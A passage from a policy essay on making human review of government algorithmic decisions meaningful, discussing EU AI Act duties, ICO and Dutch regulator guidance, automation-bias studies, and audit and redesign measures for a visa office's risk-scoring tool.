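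Article 14 of the AI Act mainly binds the suppliers of high-risk systems, who must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must enable the overseer to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in the work.

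Neither article sets a minimum time per file or a share of errors that reviewers must catch. A visa office could argue that it complies because officers have taken a course on automation bias and can reverse a high-risk mark, even if its daily target leaves them four minutes per file.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, but EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. A second person may help less than expected. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, found that two-person crews in a simulated flight task were as likely as people working alone to follow wrong automated advice. Those crews worked together, however, and separate checks might work better.

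In Britain, the ICO has applied its criteria to a case much like the visa file. *Meaningful human involvement*, part of the ICO's March 2026 report on recruitment, includes a case study in which software rates job candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on green candidates and only glances at red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated. The visa officer did more than glance, since the officer found the deposit in four minutes, but the example shows that proper training is not enough if nobody carries out the review. The Austrian court that approved AMAS gave training and guidelines more weight.

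Most employers the ICO dealt with believed that their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence they supplied often suggested otherwise, especially for low-scoring candidates. The ICO offers them a choice between giving every candidate a real review and acknowledging that the decision is automated, in which case the legal safeguards apply. Its draft guidance also tells organisations to record how a person was involved in each decision. The guidance was not yet final on 13 November 2026, when *AdTech 3.0* (2026), the ICO's report on online advertising, listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

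The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gives more practical advice in its consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). It asks organisations to examine the reviewer, the technology, the working process and the management of the whole system. It expects reviewers to notice facts that software handles badly, such as a misplaced comma that makes an ordinary sum look like fraud, or an address field that is empty because the person's address is protected. The authority published its final guidance on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

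The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens has since found that the Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, could not easily show that its reviews meet this standard. The Belastingdienst uses more than 100 tools to select cases for attention, the oldest from about 1994. It reported human involvement for more than three quarters of them and none for almost 15 per cent. In *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), an explanatory document sent with a letter to the Belastingdienst, the regulator replied that the Belastingdienst still had to assess whether this involvement was meaningful. The Belastingdienst listed this among three serious concerns in its own response.

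### Conditions that an auditor can check

The rules and guidance come down to five conditions, each of which leaves traces that an auditor can look for.

| Condition | What an auditor could check in the visa office |
|---|---|
| Authority | Whether an officer can reverse the mark alone, or needs approval that agreement does not require |
| Competence | Whether officers know which facts raise the mark and how often it is wrong |
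| Independent information | Whether officers see facts that the software did not use, and can question the applicant |
| Time | How many minutes officers have, compared with how long a full reading takes |
| Freedom from penalty | What happens to officers who wrongly overrule the mark, compared with those who wrongly follow it |

In 2019 the ICO said reviewers must be confident that they will not be penalised for overriding a system, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). This condition is easy to overlook because an office can punish disagreement without forbidding it. In Polish job centres, by contrast, a handbook for counsellors stated that the system recorded every change, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. A trainer also warned them not to correct profiles, because the ministry would check and they would have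 to explain themselves. Counsellors then rarely changed a profile.

Authorities have to check their officers' work, but the Dutch regulator acknowledges that monitoring can discourage officers from disagreeing with algorithmic recommendations. Treating mistaken approvals and mistaken refusals the same way would reduce this problem. If an officer has to attend a meeting after granting a visa to someone who overstays, an officer who refuses an obviously reliable applicant should have to attend one too.

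Like Wagner's criteria, these conditions make independent judgment possible but do not guarantee it. The measures below are meant to make it more likely or to reveal when it is missing.

### Deciding before the mark appears

An office can hide the algorithm's mark until the officer has read the file and recorded a provisional decision. This technique, called cognitive forcing, counters anchoring, the tendency to hold on to the first figure or label one sees. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests asking officials to decide several cases before the algorithm does and comparing the results.

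*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested whether the way an AI's suggestions are presented affects over-reliance on them. Its 199 online participants chose low-carbohydrate substitutes for ingredients in meals. In some versions, they had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it or ask for it. These versions reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and people who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more.

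The experiment supports the mechanism, but its participants had no backlog or manager. A visa officer with a daily target could enter a provisional "refuse" without reading the file, then make the actual decision once the mark appeared. The office could detect this from how long officers took and how often they changed their provisional decisions.

Hiding the mark also takes time that the software was supposed to save. If the first reading takes six minutes longer, 1,000 files require another 100 hours of work. Hiding the mark cannot help an asylum caseworker who starts from a machine-written summary, because the software has already selected the information she reads first. She would have to read the transcript before the summary, which would then be of little use except to check her memory.

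### Reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing

IPIC, the Home Office's enforcement tool, requires reasons only from caseworkers who reject a recommendation. An office could remove this imbalance by also asking for reasons when caseworkers accept one. The Dutch regulator proposes that reviewers be able to justify accepting an output as well as rejecting it, but does not cite a test of the idea.

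Indirect evidence suggests that requiring officers to write reasons could help. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that participants in a simulated flight task were less prone to automation bias when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But writing a reason is only one form of accountability, and an officer can do it without thinking. Croydon's officers justified different grants with nearly the same paragraph.

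The form should therefore ask for details that stock text can't supply, such as one fact in the file that supports the decision and one that counts against it. For the woman's refusal, the officer would have to write down the deposit and then look for a fact in her favour, and should find the earlier trip. An auditor could later check both facts against the file. If this took two minutes per file, an officer with 40 files a day would spend 80 minutes on it, so the office would have to lower its daily target or accept that officers would spend less time reading each file.

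### Planted errors and random checks

The Dutch draft suggests planting errors regularly, which it calls "mystery shopping". Airport security has long used a similar method. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of ordinary bags, and screeners learn afterwards whether they missed one.

Testing reviewers with planted errors may improve their vigilance as well as measure it, because people are worse at finding things that seldom appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for objects in cluttered images. They missed 7 per cent of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. A visa officer whose software is wrong once in 100 files may miss errors for the same reason, and planted errors would make mistakes less rare. This is an inference, since spotting an object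 in a picture differs from judging an employer's letter.

Testing officers with planted errors requires someone to invent believable errors and stop any wrong decision that results, which may delay a real applicant. Invented files avoid the delay but take longer to prepare. The office should also use the results as feedback, at least at first, because officers who expect a trap may overrule good recommendations to be safe.

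Random audits take less staff time. Suppose a senior officer decides 200 refused cases again without seeing the mark or the first decision, and finds that 10 should have succeeded. At 20 minutes each, this takes about 67 hours. If the office refuses 6,000 people a year, roughly 160 to 540 of them probably received a wrong decision. But the audit identifies only the 10 in the sample. To help the others, the office has to find what the mistakes have in common and reopen the files that share it.

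This is why the ICO does not accept spot checks as human involvement, although they are a good way to test whether that involvement works. Audits also need consequences. Schwarzmann proposes that external auditors check a tool's fairness, accuracy and bias, and that an authority must correct any problems before using it.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests another kind of random check, which adds some people whom the software did not select to those it selected for further review. Officials then can't assume that everyone they review is suspicious, and the authority using the software learns what it misses. The drawback is extra scrutiny for people who gave no cause for it. German tax law already has such a rule, requiring tax offices that use automated risk management to randomly select a sufficient number of returns for full examination by officials.

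### Time, explanations and training

Researchers have not isolated the effect of caseload targets on officers' deference to algorithmic recommendations, so the case for limiting caseloads rests on arithmetic and inspectors' reports. The Dutch regulator sets no minimum review time because the right amount depends on the decision. It recommends testing the review process before launch. An office could use that test to time several officers as they read test files in full, then set the target accordingly.

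If a full reading takes 12 minutes instead of four, 1,000 files take 200 hours instead of 67. An office could reduce this time by reserving the longer reading for files that an officer is inclined to refuse. With 300 such files, the total would be about 107 hours. Officers in a hurry might then grant visas to avoid the longer reading, so the office would have to audit grants as well.

Explanations of the output help only in some circumstances. They did little for the Dutch police officers who rated a system's advice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reported five experiments in which 731 participants used a simulated AI to find the way out of a maze. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanation made checking the answer easier than solving the maze themselves. By this logic, "high risk because we found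 no record of earlier travel" is a useful explanation because the officer can check it against the passport in seconds, while a list of 40 weighted factors is too hard to check to be useful.

The output's appearance may also matter. The Dutch draft proposes neutral colours instead of red, and specific warnings instead of one general score. A warning such as "Check the employer's letter" gives the officer a task instead of a conclusion such as "high risk". These proposals are plausible and cheap to implement, but the draft does not report tests of them.

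Training has better evidence behind it. In the study of flight crews, instruction about automation bias reduced how often people followed wrong advice, but not how often they missed problems the system had failed to report. A trained visa officer may therefore resist a mistaken high-risk mark and still miss a forged bank statement in a file marked low-risk. Planting both kinds of error in case files would show whether the training worked.

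### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Improving the review assumes that human oversight is worth improving. Green (2022) disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. His argument has four steps:

1. Governments rely heavily on people to control the harms of algorithms. Green surveyed 41 policies that do so by restricting fully automated decisions, preserving officials' discretion or requiring meaningful human input.
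2. These policies protect the public only if people can recognise bad output and correct it.
3. The evidence suggests that people often cannot do this. They follow wrong advice, overrule good advice and can add biases of their own.
4. The promise of oversight therefore makes faulty tools seem acceptable without repairing them, and lets agencies and vendors escape responsibility for the harm.

He concludes that human oversight should not be the main safeguard.

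The dispute is mostly about the third step. People can sometimes oversee software: child welfare workers in Allegheny County often resisted wrong scores, and the units that check airline passengers' data rejected at least five in six matches. But Green's argument requires only that an authority is not entitled to assume they can. The evidence on bail judges supports this, since they mostly did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

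Evidence also supports his fourth step. The US Department of Homeland Security argued that some tools did not need extra safeguards because a human reviewer was involved. The evidence on blame is more mixed, since recommendations may have shielded Kentucky's judges from blame.

Green's alternative is institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for this kind of decision and provide evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. For example, a visa office might have to test its officers on 300 closed files that contain 60 known software errors. If they caught only 18, the office would have to change the design and test again, or give up the tool. Applicants would no longer have to prove that an officer deferred to the software.

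Green objects to treating officials' presence as proof of safety, but he does not propose to remove them. One reply is that people catch some errors, and catching 18 is better than catching none. Another is that a person can respond to facts nobody anticipated, such as the protected address, so removing officials would end individual assessment. Both are good objections to full automation, but they do not answer Green's argument.

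Institutional oversight can also become a formality, which is a more serious problem. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that staff at the Dutch tax authority had carried out a data protection impact assessment for fewer than 10 per cent of the selection tools, and the recommended human rights assessment for none. But the regulator discovered this by asking for the assessments, and nobody can check in the same way whether an officer thought about a recommendation before accepting it. That is a strong reason to prefer Green's approach as the starting point, with human review as one of the things the institution must test.

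Testing should continue after launch, because officers may become less careful after hundreds of sensible recommendations, and suppliers change their software. Caputo proposes that American agencies follow a new procedure when an update effectively changes the rule that a system applies, and that courts defer to agencies that have audited their tools against set standards. One audit can efficiently cover many decisions, but a tool that passes may be wrong about two people in every 100. A court that defers to the audit should still be able to examine those people's files.

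### Automating openly, or regulating every tool

An authority can avoid the pretence of human review by admitting that software decides. Since 2017, Germany's general law on administrative procedure has allowed fully automated rulings where a specific legal provision permits them and the official would have neither discretion nor a margin of assessment (room to judge whether an open-ended condition is met). The authority must still consider relevant facts that the person reports and the automated process would miss. A taxpayer, for example, can send a return to an official by filling in its free-text field.

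This works for a rule such as "the applicant must be under 25 and in full-time education". Everyone knows what decided the case, and the authority can correct a faulty rule for everybody at once. It might work for income limits in the Dutch benefits tool Avola, which encodes written law, but it would work much less well where a caseworker has to judge whether two people really share a household.

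When officials review only the automated decisions that people contest, human attention depends on the affected person's willingness to complain. If 50 of 1,000 automated refusals are wrong and one in five of the people wrongly refused objects, even a perfect appeal system leaves 40 errors uncorrected. In Germany, people can generally ask the authority to reconsider, but some states have abolished this step for many decisions, so people there have to go to court. Officials who hear objections also need time and independent information, or they will only repeat the system's output.

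Another approach is to regulate every tool that shapes a decision, whatever role the official plays. Canada's directive largely does this, and Schwarzmann recommends a similar approach for Britain. She calls all such software "automated recommendation-making tools", whether it assists officials or replaces them. Canada's immigration department also bans tools that automate refusals or whose results nobody can explain, and she wants Britain to adopt both bans.

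Under this approach, an authority gains nothing by adding a nominal reviewer, but the rules could cover a very large number of tools, because even a spreadsheet that rearranges a file can influence a decision. Schwarzmann's proposed right to appeal at every stage where a tool is involved would also be hard to administer. An applicant whose file the software sorted, scored and summarised might have three appeals before anyone had refused her application. It would make more sense to allow a separate challenge only where a stage has its own consequences, such as a home visit or a long delay.

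The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), advised that authorities may use automated risk selection without a specific law if they have examined and dealt with the risk of discrimination and a person then meaningfully reviews the selected cases. In a later letter to the tax authority, it added that being selected must not automatically have other significant effects and that people must be able to know about the selection. It makes sense to regulate the selection itself, because a reviewer cannot undo a delay that has already happened.

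### Redesigning the visa file

The condition in German law would rule out an automated refusal of the woman's visa, because an official has to judge whether she intends to go home. The visa office would therefore keep its officer but change the order of the work.

The officer would open the file without the software's mark and have ten minutes to read it. The office would check large deposits in every file, or in flagged files and a random share of low-risk ones, so that the check no longer depended only on what the software flagged. The officer would find the deposit and the punctual return, record a provisional decision to grant the visa if the money had an innocent source, and ask the applicant about it. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that research on oversight concentrates on the official and neglects whether the person being judged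 can question the decision. Asking the applicant about the deposit partly answers this objection and gives the officer information the software never had.

Suppose she replies that she sold her car and attaches the contract. The officer now sees the mark, with the explanation that she has travelled abroad only once. The officer can weigh that against her punctual return and needs no manager's approval for either decision. The officer could still refuse, for instance if the contract looked false, but would have to record what counted in her favour, and the letter would mention the mark.

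The longer reading and the written facts add about eight minutes per file to the original four, or 133 hours for every 1,000 applications, not counting time spent answering letters or planting errors. The office would then have both a provisional and a final decision for each file. If independent reviewers found that the final decisions were no better than the provisional ones, there would be no reason to show officers the mark. If the office could not spare the extra time, it could seek legal authority to let the software openly approve the simplest applications, and spend the time saved on files that might end in refusal.
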